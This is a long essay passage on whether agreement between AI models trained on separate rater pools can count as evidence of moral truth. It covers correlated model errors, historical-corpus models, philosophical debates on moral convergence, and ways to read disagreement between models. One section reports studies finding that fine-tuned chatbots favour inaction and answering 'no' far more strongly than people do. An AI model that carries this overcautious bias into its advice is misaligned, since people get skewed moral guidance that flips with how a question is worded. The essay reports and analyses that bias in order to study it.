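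The models' verdicts diverged between languages. On UniMoral, Farid and colleagues scored the verdicts against the majority judgment of people who spoke the same language, where 1 is a perfect match. The models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Some of the gap may reflect the models' poor Hindi or Arabic rather than different moral views.

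The reasoning was more alike across languages. Farid and colleagues examined the explanations of one model, Qwen-3.5-27B, and had a Llama model label the ethical framework behind each. Utilitarian reasoning, which judges acts by their consequences, was the most common in five of the six languages, while reasoning from duties was the most common in Hindi. A human expert checked 40 of the explanations, in English and Hindi only, and broadly agreed with the labels.

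To look for the source of such reasoning, Farid and colleagues examined another model, OLMo-2-32B, because its developers publish its training data. They used a tool that finds phrases in a reply that also appear word for word in that data. In about 26,000 English replies, about 3.1% of the text matched, and the share was similarly low in the other languages. The overlap was almost the same for correct and incorrect verdicts. More than 90% of the matching documents for English replies came from a single large web crawl, compared with about half for Chinese and 18% for Russian.

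This is good evidence that OLMo doesn't usually recite passages when it reasons about moral questions. Farid and colleagues also conclude that models can share moral reasoning without sharing training evidence, but their method can't establish this. A person who has read a hundred essays against slavery can write another that shares hardly a phrase with any of them, even though they got the opinion from those essays.

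Exact matching also misses influence across languages. A Hindi reply will mostly match Hindi documents, because the wording has to be identical. If the model learned its attitude from English articles and expressed it in Hindi, the tool would not find those articles. The replies in all six languages came from one set of parameters, which English text had shaped more than text in any other language. Farid and colleagues also warn that a match does not show that a document caused a verdict.

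The tracing also covered only one model, so it can't show what two models have in common. Researchers could compare two models' training data directly if both developers published it, but few developers publish theirs. Otherwise, researchers can infer the dependence between the models from their answers.

### Counting the same mistakes

Two good models often agree on factual questions because both are right. That can't explain why they make the same mistake, so shared errors are a better sign of a common source than agreement in general.

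Kim and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question that both got wrong. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. Pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected if each model had picked a wrong option at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.

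Random choice underestimates how often independent models give the same wrong answer, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose that models that miss a question pick the first wrong option 70% of the time and each of the other two 15% of the time. Two independent models that both err will match 53.5% of the time, compared with one third if they chose at random. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by estimating how tempting each wrong option is from the answers of the remaining models. In the moral test, this correction could remove too much. If all the models learned the same false claim from the web, the claim would look like a tempting option, and the correction would subtract the dependence that researchers are looking for.

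*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) adapts Cohen's kappa. Its observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option, averaged over the questions. Its chance agreement is the agreement expected from two models with the same accuracies but independent errors. Two models that are each right 90% of the time on four-option questions would agree on about 81.3% of them by chance, nearly always because both are right. If they actually agree on 90%, the score is (0.90 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46.

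Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models in its band from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models fine-tuned to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of it. This is a problem for the moral test because the models best able to understand a moral question are probably also the least independent.

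### The effective number of independent models

Researchers can convert the correlation between models' errors into an estimate of how many independent models a group is worth. For each model, they list the questions and write 1 where it was wrong and 0 where it was right. They then correlate every pair of lists and take the average, $\rho$. The effective number of models is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

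The formula comes from a variance calculation, which *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out for yes-or-no votes. If $n$ independent models each err with probability $p$, the share that errs has variance $p(1-p)/n$. If the errors of every pair of models have correlation $\rho$, the variance is $1 + (n-1)\rho$ times as large. The effective number of models is the size of an independent group with the same variance.

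With 20 models and a pairwise correlation of $\rho = 0.6$, the effective number of independent models is 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.6), or about 1.6. Adding models hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed $1/\rho$, which is 1.67 here.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority view of 100 human annotators counted as correct. Several other 2026 papers measured the same kind of correlation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on rough numerical estimates, and *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested leading models on hard multiple-choice questions. The last column of the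 table gives the formula's result for each paper.

| Source | Number of models | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 15 | about 0.65 | 1.5 |
| *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* | 15 | 0.38 | 2.4 |

People aren't fully independent either, but they are more independent than the models. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, and Kohli's human annotators had an effective number between 4.0 and 5.8, depending on the dataset.

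#### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that every pair of models is equally correlated. In Kohli's panel the correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, but a second method that doesn't need this assumption gave 2.16, close to the formula's 2.18. The assumption would be less safe for a group such as five versions of Llama and one model trained on separate text.

The effective number also describes how much the average vote varies, whereas the moral test depends mostly on unanimity. All nine of Kohli's models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent models would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same accuracy. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* reports that 15 models were all wrong on 6 of 200 hard questions. Their average correlation was 0.38, but it would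 have had to be 0.64 to produce that many joint failures. With only six cases, the size of the discrepancy is uncertain, but it suggests that unanimous agreement may be weaker evidence than the effective number implies.

A third problem is that $\rho$ doesn't show why the errors coincide. Models that have nothing in common can get the same hard questions wrong. Kohli adjusted for difficulty in several ways, and it accounted for between 7% and about a third of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Mistakes in the answer key can also make errors coincide, because two models that give the right answer will both be marked wrong. An audit in *Shared Item-Level Error* flagged 5.5% of the answers as possible mistakes, and leaving them out made little difference.

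### Why factual errors may be a poor guide to moral verdicts

The correlation measured on factual questions may be lower or higher than the correlation on moral ones. Companies write guidelines about violence, sex and discrimination but have no reason to write any about factual matters such as the boiling point of lead, so models' moral answers may be more alike than their factual ones. But raters disagree more about divorce than about boiling points, so feedback from different groups of raters may make models' moral answers differ more.

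The evidence is mixed. Kohli's panel had an effective number of 2.0 when choosing the better of two replies, a task closer to moral judgment than deciding whether one sentence follows from another. But in Parikh's data, "virtue" was one of the least concentrated categories. Its most common answer, "honesty", had a 23% share, compared with 95% for "oak". However, naming a virtue is different from making a moral judgment, and a yes-or-no question leaves much less room for answers to differ.

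Facts about cultures may be a closer proxy for moral questions than facts about chemistry, because text about cultures can be slanted. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the features of 300 writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them. Researchers could ask similar questions about families, punishment and religion in their raters' countries.

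Researchers could also measure the correlation between the models' errors on moral questions, using the raters' shared view in place of an answer key. On questions where all the pools of raters agree, a model's answer counts as an error if it differs from theirs. If two models depart from the raters on the same questions, they probably have something else in common, such as training material. But models that track moral truth would also depart together wherever all the raters are mistaken, so a high correlation could come from either cause.

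Nobody knows the right value of $\rho$ for moral questions, so it seems best to report results for a range of values. For 20 models, the effective number is 3.0 at a correlation of 0.3 and 1.1 at a correlation of 0.9. Across this range, 20 models count as no more than three independent models.

### Keeping the training text separate

Pretraining models on separate text directly addresses the problem of shared training material, but using different documents is not enough. If researchers split a web crawl randomly in half, no page appears in both halves, but both contain the same opinions in about the same proportions. Two models trained on these halves would agree for much the same reasons as two models trained on the whole crawl.

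The corpora need different authors as well as different pages, so researchers would do better to divide text by language, place or period. Some overlap will remain, because an Arabic corpus and a Spanish corpus will both contain versions of the same news agency reports, novels and passages from scripture, and a search for identical wording won't find them. The fine-tuning has to be separate too, because if one model writes the example replies for both languages, the models being compared share a source again.

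The main drawback is that there may not be enough text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a project to train Polish models only on writing from before 1918, cites a rule of thumb of 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) for each parameter. By that rule, an existing corpus of one million Polish words from 1830 to 1918 would support a model with about 100,000 parameters. The project assembled 3.1 billion words, which would support roughly 300 million parameters. Even that model would be tiny, and it may not understand a moral dilemma well enough for its answer to mean anything.

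#### Models that stop at a date

Unlike a modern corpus, old text can't contain a chatbot's output, a company's guidelines or anything from the internet. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on English text from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98% of the 54 billion tokens came from digitised books in Harvard's library. By the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, that is only enough for about 2.7 billion parameters, so they trained the model on the text about two and a half times. A larger model, Talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) takes a similar approach with pre-modern works in Classical Chinese, which should share very few authors with Harvard's English books.

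These models are weak by current standards. TypewriterLM answered 43% of a set of easy science questions correctly, compared with 77% for a modern Qwen model about half its size. Its training text is also a narrow sample of its time, because most people alive before 1913 never published a book. Modern models were probably trained on many of the same old books, so a historical model and a modern one are not fully separate.

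Later knowledge also leaks into the training data. Scanned books carry library stamps and catalogue notes, which Luo and colleagues tried to filter out. They report that Talkie correctly identified who was American president in 1936, six years after its cutoff.

Fine-tuning is a bigger danger, because nobody from 1913 can write example replies, and using a modern model to write them brings modern attitudes back in. Luo and colleagues accepted a reply only if its words came from the historical source passage, apart from a short list of function words such as "the". But Claude Opus wrote the questions for their first 1,000 examples, and a modern model helped choose which examples to keep, so the procedure still let in some modern influence.

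In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people each talk to either Talkie or OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and guess whether the model would call morally contested situations good, bad or neither. People who talked to Talkie became less inclined to see the past as more moral than the present, compared with those who talked to GPT-5.5. This suggests that Talkie's moral answers differ noticeably from a modern model's, but the experiment measured the participants' views, not how often the two models disagree. Yakura and colleagues point out that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff date, and that a historical model's answers don't establish what people of the period believed.

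The form of the question matters more for historical models than for modern ones. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. Models pretrained only on historical text did best when scored on the probabilities they gave to a set of supplied answers, but they could not match commercial models at writing answers. Researchers should therefore compare the probabilities that a historical model gives to "justifiable" and "not justifiable" rather than judge an essay it writes.

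Historical models could also supply the base model for the most informative combination in the crossed design, which needs one that leans the same way as the raters who think beating a child is justifiable. Such a model may be hard to find among modern ones, but a pre-1914 model may lean that way. Researchers would have to make sure that no modern model wrote its fine-tuning examples.

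## Checking whether the populations share a bias

Even models that share no training material can agree because all their raters made the same mistake. Testing the models on questions that divide the raters gives some protection, but many important moral questions no longer divide anyone. Raters in almost any country would condemn slavery, so models trained on their feedback will condemn it too. The strength of this agreement as evidence depends on why the populations agree, which philosophers have debated for decades using the history of human societies.

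### The argument from convergence

The philosopher Michael Smith thought that moral argument tends to lead people to agree. Argument has helped to settle disputes that once looked hopeless, such as those over democracy and women's rights, so Smith expected today's disputes to end too if everyone were rational and fully informed. He thought the best explanation for this agreement is that people are gradually discovering moral truths that are far from obvious. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* (Hassan, 2019) quotes this argument from Smith's 1994 book to attack it.

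Michael Huemer made a more historical case in 2016. He uses "liberalism" to mean the broad view that people are moral equals, individuals deserve respect, and gratuitous violence and coercion are wrong. Over the centuries, societies around the world have moved towards this view on many issues, including slavery, torture, war and votes for women. In Europe, the murder rate fell from 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to 3 today, and Huemer attributes part of the fall to a change in values. *A debunking explanation for moral progress* (Cofnas, 2019) sets out Huemer's reasoning roughly as follows.

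1. Societies have converged on liberal values across many different issues.
2. Moral realism predicts convergence, because people can come to recognise what is true.
3. Anti-realism predicts that values will diverge.
4. So the best explanation of the convergence is that liberalism is true and people have recognised it.

Huemer rejects biological evolution as an alternative explanation because it is too slow to account for changes that took two centuries. Economic change might explain the end of slavery, but votes for women and the decline of torture would each need a separate explanation. He thinks it would be a large coincidence if unrelated causes had all pushed in the same direction.

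If Huemer is right, even a model that only copied its raters would tend to give correct verdicts wherever societies have converged.

### Self-interest and empathy

Cofnas rejects the third step. He thinks anti-realists should also expect convergence, because most people benefit from liberal rules. In any hierarchy, most people are near the bottom, and they don't like being beaten, robbed or ordered about. When they gain power, they tend to set up rules that protect them.

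Cofnas's oldest evidence comes from nomadic hunter-gatherers. He says every such society that anthropologists have observed, from the Amazon to the Australian outback, forbids political hierarchy among men and requires people to share food. Farming later produced larger populations, with armies and rulers that were much harder to resist. On this account, modern liberalism is partly a return to the rules of hunter-gatherers.

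Cofnas's other cause is empathy. People tend to sympathise with those they live among, and they become more sensitive to violence as it becomes rarer. A realist could reply that empathy is how we detect moral truth. Cofnas answers that natural selection shaped empathy because helping relatives and people who return favours aided survival, so realists need to show why it would also track moral truth. Eyesight evolved too, but we can trust it because we can explain why seeing accurately helped our ancestors survive. Nobody has explained equally well why detecting moral truth would have helped them.

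The history of revolutions supports Cofnas's emphasis on self-interest. The American colonists demanded equality for themselves but not for their slaves. In 1780 an enslaved woman called Bett heard a public reading of the Massachusetts constitution, which declared that all men are born free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. Cofnas asks why the colonists hadn't applied their principle to her if they had recognised a moral truth. Realists can reply that people often miss the consequences of what they know, but the colonists missed the ones that went against their own interests, which is suspicious.

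The hunter-gatherers also help test whether agreement between separate societies is a good guide to truth, because many of them had little or no contact with one another. They agreed that men within the group were equals, but most also gave outsiders very little protection. In studies that Cofnas cites, warfare caused between 8% and 59% of male deaths. If agreement among isolated societies were a reliable sign of moral truth, it would support their treatment of outsiders as well as equality among men within the group.

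Cofnas doesn't claim to have refuted realism. He concludes that convergence by itself supports neither side, since both can predict it.

### Agreement that doesn't come from good reasons

Smith's argument works only if people changed their minds because the arguments were sound. Hassan lists other ways a debate can end in agreement. A good speaker can persuade people with a bad argument, and people may give way to a speaker because they find them attractive. People also conform. In an experiment that Muzafer Sherif published in 1936, participants watched a stationary spot of light that appeared to move, and at first they reported very different movements. When they described the movements in a group, their reports converged, although none of them had learned anything new about the light.

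Power can also settle an argument. A majority can refuse to take a minority seriously, or control the institutions that teach the minority's children what is right. Hassan's example is the Christianisation of Scandinavia between the 8th and 12th centuries, when conversion offered wealth to the nobility and protection from the Germans to the Danes.

Scientists can be vain and conformist too, but Hassan thinks their agreement is better evidence because they usually agree about how to settle a dispute. Two biologists who disagree can often name an experiment that would show which is right. People who disagree about euthanasia can offer thought experiments and analogies, but they don't agree about how much these prove.

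Huemer's best reply is that such local causes can't explain a broad trend across many countries and issues. Hassan answers that a single social process could explain it, such as the one Friedrich Nietzsche described. Nietzsche thought that weak and oppressed people had promoted equality and compassion to protect themselves from the strong, and that these values spread because most people in any hierarchy find them useful. Hassan doesn't defend this account, and says only that explanations of this kind are available. Their availability shows that the trend doesn't establish realism, but the trend could still be some evidence for it.

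The same influences can affect rater pools. Raters who compare two replies may prefer the better-written one, and raters who can see each other's scores may move towards the majority. Researchers can limit these effects by matching the opposing replies in style and length and by collecting each rater's judgments privately.

### Societies that influence one another

Huemer's coincidence is only surprising if the changes were independent, and Hopster (2019) argues in *Explaining historical moral convergence* that they weren't. Campaigners for racial and sexual equality in the United States borrowed each other's appeals to rights. The American Revolution set a precedent for the French one, and India's independence movement inspired others. Governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights through the United Nations after the Second World War, so its near-global acceptance doesn't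 show that two hundred countries reached the same view independently. Agreement between models that learned from each other's replies has the same problem.

Many societies have also become richer and healthier, and have moved from farming to industry, for reasons that have little to do with ethics. Hopster thinks moral rules often help people cooperate, so societies with similar problems will tend to arrive at similar rules. He adds that people dislike inconsistency, and campaigners can use this to extend a privilege from one group to another.

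Hopster's strongest example is the end of slavery. People had argued against slavery long before the abolitionist movement became powerful. He cites historical work by Nigel Pleasants, who found that abolitionists succeeded only once wage labour offered a competitive alternative. If people ended slavery because they recognised that it was wrong, it is hard to see why the earlier arguments failed.

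Hopster concludes that the history fits anti-realism better. The timing of abolition doesn't settle this. Huemer thinks people make moral progress by overcoming bias, and slave owners may have found it easier to recognise slavery as unjust once they could afford to give it up. Hopster's stronger point is that realists haven't explained how people detect moral truths. Huemer even leaves open that these truths have no causal influence on anyone. The test of AI models has the same gap, because nobody can say how training would make a model's verdicts depend on moral truth.

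### Moral truth as enlightened self-interest

Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, accepts Cofnas's history but thinks it undermines only what he calls robust realism, the view that moral facts don't depend on what anyone wants. On enlightened self-interest realism, which goes back to Thomas Hobbes, moral facts are facts about how people can best achieve their own ends, including ends that come from sympathy for others. If that view is right, people who pursue their long-term interests are tracking moral truth.

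Arvan argues that oppression is bad for the oppressed and, in the long run, often bad for the oppressors too, because people who suffer tend to revolt. He also cites theories that explain how self-interest leads to fairness. For example, the philosopher David Gauthier argued that markets create burdens such as pollution, so a rational person should want a bargain that divides them, and other people will freely accept only a fair bargain. Historians could look for evidence that societies became more liberal in this way, and Arvan thinks such evidence would confirm the theory as observations of falling bodies confirm a theory of gravity.

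Critics object that this describes prudence, not morality. Arvan replies that philosophers dispute whether moral truths must be independent of what people want. A harder problem is that some tyrants and slave owners benefit from oppression all their lives. Arvan admits this, and says it raises the question of whether moral rules apply to everyone in all circumstances. Most people would struggle to accept a theory that left any doubt that a prosperous slave owner was doing wrong.

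Even if Arvan is right, agreement between trained models would add little to his evidence, which comes from people who learn what serves their interests by living with the results. A fine-tuned model hasn't been enslaved or faced a revolt, so it could only pass on what its raters and the writers of its training text had learned.

### How much agreement could show

Sauer (2019), in *The Argument from Agreement*, goes further than Cofnas and argues that agreement counts against realism. He says that if there were moral facts independent of our minds, we should expect a lot of moral disagreement, and we don't find much. One reason to expect disagreement is that independent facts are often hard to discover. Astronomers disagreed for centuries about the layout of the solar system, whereas opinions that come from a common human nature would match without any investigation. But the amount of disagreement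 depends on the question. In the World Values Survey, countries differ much less about theft than about homosexuality.

Sauer's argument mirrors the better-known argument that disagreement counts against realism. Huemer replies to anti-realists that if divergence is evidence against realism, convergence must be evidence for it. Hassan denies this symmetry. Probability theory implies that Huemer is right about the direction of the evidence, but one effect can be much larger than the other.

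Suppose societies would have a 95% chance of converging if realism were true and a 90% chance if it were false, the same figures as for the AI philosophers earlier. Convergence would again be almost no evidence for realism, moving someone from 50% confidence in realism to 51%, but divergence would move them down to 33%.

Sauer would put the first figure below the second. If the figures were 60% and 90%, convergence would lower the probability of realism from 50% to 40%. Much of the dispute is therefore about how likely agreement would be if there were moral truths. We can't estimate that likelihood from history, because we have only one history and don't know whether there are moral truths in it.

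Realists don't have to expect convergence. Hassan cites Sarah McGrath as denying that fundamental disagreement would refute realism. For example, two people might start from moral assumptions so different that even perfect reasoning would never lead them to agree, though one of them was right. This protects realism from disagreement, but the less strongly a theory predicts agreement, the less agreement can support it.

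### Views on which agreement makes a verdict true

So far we have treated agreement as evidence of moral truth, as matching guesses are evidence of the number of marbles in a jar. On some views, moral truth instead depends on agreement, much as a banknote has value because people accept it. Smith holds that a moral claim is true only if the desires of fully rational creatures would converge. If fully rational people would never converge on opposing the beating of children, then on his view it couldn't be a moral truth that beating them is wrong.

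The agreement that matters here is hypothetical. Actual people are often tired, misinformed or selfish, so it isn't enough that Americans and Jordanians give the same answer in a survey. On this view, slavery could have been wrong even when most people accepted it, since they might have rejected it if they had been better informed and more rational.

Agreement among trained models wouldn't directly support a moral judgment. A developer could train a thousand models to approve of slavery, and nobody would think this made slavery right. For their agreement to count, the models would at least have to be rational creatures with desires of their own, and they would have to reach it through reflection rather than through the developer's choice of raters. Current models probably don't meet the first condition, and models that learned their verdicts from feedback don't meet the second.

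The models might still predict what reflective people would agree on. To test this, researchers could collect each pool's feedback twice, before and after the raters have read the relevant facts and the best arguments on each side. If two pools start far apart, and the models trained on the later feedback agree much more than those trained on the earlier feedback, that is weak evidence about what people would agree on after reflection. It is weak because Hassan's worry about persuasive but unsound arguments also applies to the reading material, and a few hours of reading would not make the raters fully rational.

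### Testing for a known bias

Researchers can't list every error that people share, but they can check whether the models reproduce one that psychologists have documented. A good candidate is omission bias, the tendency to prefer harm caused by inaction to harm caused by action. Suppose a disease will kill 10 in every 10,000 children and a vaccine against it will kill 5 in every 10,000. A parent with a strong omission bias would refuse the vaccine, even though refusing doubles the child's risk of death.

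Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, looked for this bias in GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 by comparing them with 285 people from a representative American sample on 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that the models preferred inaction in the dilemmas more strongly than people did, whether or not the action broke a moral rule. The models also tended to answer "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse their advice. They showed the same two biases in two further experiments, one with 474 new participants and reworded dilemmas and one with everyday cases based on a Reddit forum.

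404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, on questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it meant acting or doing nothing. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing. Rewording a question to ask about the opposite behaviour shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the models' by between 9.8 and 33.7 points.

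The models' bias was much stronger than people's, so they can't have been simply copying typical human judgments. Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot had both biases, but the pretrained version and Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, had neither. The biases therefore probably come from the way companies train chatbots, which is a common source, and not from the population. A researcher who saw only that every model preferred inaction could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

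#### Designing the questions

To separate a preference for inaction from a preference for "no", researchers need to vary both which option requires no action and which option "no" selects. For example, an employer could send £20 a month from a worker's pay to a food bank. In one version the payment is already running, and in the other the worker would have to start it. The percentages below are invented.

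| Situation | Question | Answer that gives the money | Share of answers that give it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment already running | Do you let it continue? | Yes | 70% |
| Payment already running | Do you stop it? | No | 90% |
| No payment yet | Do you start it? | Yes | 30% |
| No payment yet | Do you leave things as they are? | No | 50% |

This model gives the money 80% of the time on average when that means doing nothing and 40% when it means acting, a 40-point preference for inaction. It also gives the money 20 points more often when doing so means answering "no". Someone who asked only "Do you stop it?" and "Do you start it?" would measure a 60-point gap and attribute all of it to omission bias.

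In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers changed when the options were labeled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments could not be upheld.

The food-bank case is also a better test than the vaccine case because nobody dies in it. Many philosophers think that killing is worse than letting someone die, so a model that refuses the vaccine may be following a defensible principle. It is much harder to defend the view that whether to give £20 to a food bank depends on who filled in the form. Made-up cases are also safer than famous ones, because a model's training data may include texts that call omission bias an error and give the expected answers to the famous cases.

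#### Finding where the bias comes from

Researchers should measure the bias toward inaction in each of their own pools before training anything. The participants in Cheung and colleagues' first experiment were all American, and a bias documented in one country may be weaker elsewhere. Researchers can then compare the pretrained model, a copy fine-tuned on non-moral feedback such as recipe ratings, and the copies fine-tuned on each pool's moral judgments. They should leave the food-bank questions out of the training.

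| Pretrained model | Copy trained on recipe ratings | Copies trained on the pools | Likely source of the models' bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | The raters |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | The pretraining text |
| 0 | 40 | 40 | Fine-tuning in general |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | The models have no bias to explain |

The first row counts against the moral test. If every pool's model has learned an error that all the raters share, the models' agreement is no better evidence than the raters' own agreement on questions where all the raters agree. The last row is more encouraging, as long as the training was strong enough to pass on the bias. Researchers can check whether the training was strong enough by using an artificial pool that always prefers inaction.

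One bias is too few to support a general conclusion, and many others could be tested. *A moral Turing test* reports that two old OpenAI models reproduced a well-known pattern in which people are less willing to push someone in front of a trolley to save others than to save them in a less personal way. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models for eight biases known from psychology, so a check on this scale is feasible.

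#### Favouring one's own country

Some shared biases look different in each population. For example, people everywhere tend to put their own country first, so each population favors a different country. Cofnas cites a 2017 survey in which 57% of likely American voters thought their government spent too much on foreign aid and 6% thought it spent too little, when aid was less than 1% of the federal budget. He adds that no mainstream politician in any country proposes to share its resources with the rest of the world according to need.

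American and Jordanian raters will probably both say that a government should help its own poor before foreigners, and so will models trained on their judgments. But the raters will disagree about whether a charity should give a sum of money to a poor family in Ohio or to a poorer one in Jordan, because the same bias now favours different families. If both models choose the poorer family, their raters' patriotism can't explain the American model's answer. Researchers could treat religion or language in the same way, but the method fails for a bias in favour of people over animals, since animals can't be raters.

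### What all human raters have in common

Every rater in every pool is human and alive today. If evolution has given all humans the same moral blind spot, recruiting raters from a hundred more countries won't remove it. Training models on old books adds views from other periods, but those books would have the same blind spot because humans wrote them too.

Slavery shows how wrong a widely held view can be. Aristotle defended it, and countries around the world outlawed it only in the last two centuries. Suppose researchers had run the test in 1600, with one pool of raters from each of several societies that practised slavery. Most raters would probably have called slavery permissible. Models trained on their feedback would have done the same, and the researchers would have recorded slavery as a question on which everyone agrees. Some people already opposed it, but they might have been too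 few to change any pool's majority, and the researchers probably would not have recruited any slaves as raters.

That last omission suggests being suspicious of a verdict when the people who answer the question benefit from it and the people it harms aren't asked. Hopster reports that societies' moral views have tended to change when previously excluded groups joined the discussion. This applies to the test's standard example, whether parents may beat their children, because the raters are adults. Researchers could add a pool of teenagers, with suitable consent, or one of adults whose parents beat them.

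We can use slavery as an example of error only because we judge today that it was wrong. Someone in 1600 could likewise have dismissed the few who opposed it by pointing to how many people disagreed with them. If agreement in 1600 was poor evidence, agreement today needs more support than the fact that our views came later.

Testing for consistency provides some evidence that doesn't depend on today's moral opinions. The American revolutionaries declared that all men were created equal while keeping slaves, and anyone could see the conflict without first deciding that slavery was wrong. Researchers can look for similar conflicts in the models' verdicts. Hopster borrows an example from the philosopher Victor Kumar, in which a dog owner condemns dog fighting but eats meat from factory farms. If every pool's model condemns dog fighting but accepts eating factory-farmed meat, researchers can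 ask each model what the relevant difference is. If there isn't one, at least one of the verdicts is wrong, however many populations agree. But consistency doesn't show which one, and the dog owner could become consistent by accepting dog fighting.

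## Reading disagreement between the models

Models trained on different pools may also disagree, and models trained on American and Chinese raters could easily disagree about corporal punishment. In the sixth wave of the World Values Survey, the average rating for "parents beating children" was 1.79 in the United States, according to IHSN, and above 4 in China, according to IHSN's *World Values Survey 2012* (2021). The Chinese average was lower in the seventh wave, at about 3.3, calculated from the answer counts in IHSN's entry for China in 2018.

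Both countries' averages are low, but the majorities in the two samples disagree on whether it is ever justifiable for parents to beat their children. In the Chinese sample, 61% chose a number above 1, where 1 means "never justifiable". In the American sample, at least 56% must have chosen 1, because the 2011 average and standard deviation (1.83) could not otherwise occur together. Models that copied their raters would therefore tend to answer "sometimes" in the Chinese case and "never" in the American one. All 20 existing models that Haslett and colleagues tested leaned towards American opinion, so this split is more likely to appear after fine-tuning on each pool's judgments.

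Researchers should first check that both pools judged the same act. Our World in Data's *Parents who agree with spanking to discipline a child, United States* quotes another American survey that asks whether it is sometimes necessary to discipline a child with a "good, hard spanking". Most American parents agree, which means that many people who reject "beating" accept hitting. If the Chinese raters had a milder act in mind than the Americans did, the two models might not disagree. Describing the act specifically, for example as three blows with a belt to a nine-year-old who has stolen money, removes most of this doubt.

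### Five explanations of one disagreement

If the models still disagree about the belt, there are five main ways to explain it.

- **Modelling the raters.** Each model repeats the majority view of its own pool.
- **Different factual beliefs.** Both pools think parents should do what is best for the child, but one believes that beating teaches self-control and the other that it makes children anxious and aggressive.
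- **Different circumstances.** One principle gives different verdicts in different places. Where a boy caught stealing might be killed by a mob, a parent has a reason for harsh discipline that doesn't exist where the worst he faces is a telling-off.
- **Relativism.** Moral truth depends on a society's standards, so "never" can be true for Americans and "sometimes" for the Chinese, even if the facts and circumstances are the same.
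- **One misled model.** The question has one answer for everyone. One pool is mistaken and has passed its mistake to its model, while the other model is right.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. For example, the models might copy their raters, who might disagree because they hold different factual beliefs.

### Evidence that would separate them

Copying is the easiest to detect. If a model's verdicts match those of its own raters on nearly all the questions that divide the rater pools, and reverse when researchers train another instance of the model on the opposite judgments, the model is probably copying its raters.

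Researchers can test whether different factual beliefs cause the disagreement by writing the facts into the question. Suppose the models disagree on 30 of 40 dividing questions, but on only 12 once each question states how the act will affect the people involved. Different beliefs about those effects probably caused the other 18 disagreements. The researchers should then state the opposite facts and see whether both models change their verdicts, because a long list of harms may push any model towards "never".

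To test whether circumstances explain a disagreement, researchers can give both models the same case twice, once with the family in Ohio and once with the family in Sichuan. The table shows the answers each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | American-trained model, Ohio | American-trained model, Sichuan | Chinese-trained model, Ohio | Chinese-trained model, Sichuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling the raters | never | never | sometimes | sometimes |
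| Different factual beliefs | never | never | sometimes | sometimes |
| Different circumstances | never | sometimes | never | sometimes |
| Relativism, by the society where the act happens | never | sometimes | never | sometimes |
| Relativism, by the society of whoever judges | never | never | sometimes | sometimes |
| One misled model | never | never | sometimes | sometimes |

Relativism has two rows because relativists disagree about whose standards count, and both rows assume that the models' verdicts are true by those standards. Each version predicts the same answers as one of its rivals. Replacing place names with descriptions of local conditions would help a little, since a model that responds to circumstances should still change its verdict. But a model that changes its verdict only when the prompt contains the word "Sichuan" could be applying relativism correctly or just deferring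 to local opinion, so the case for relativism has to come from philosophical argument.

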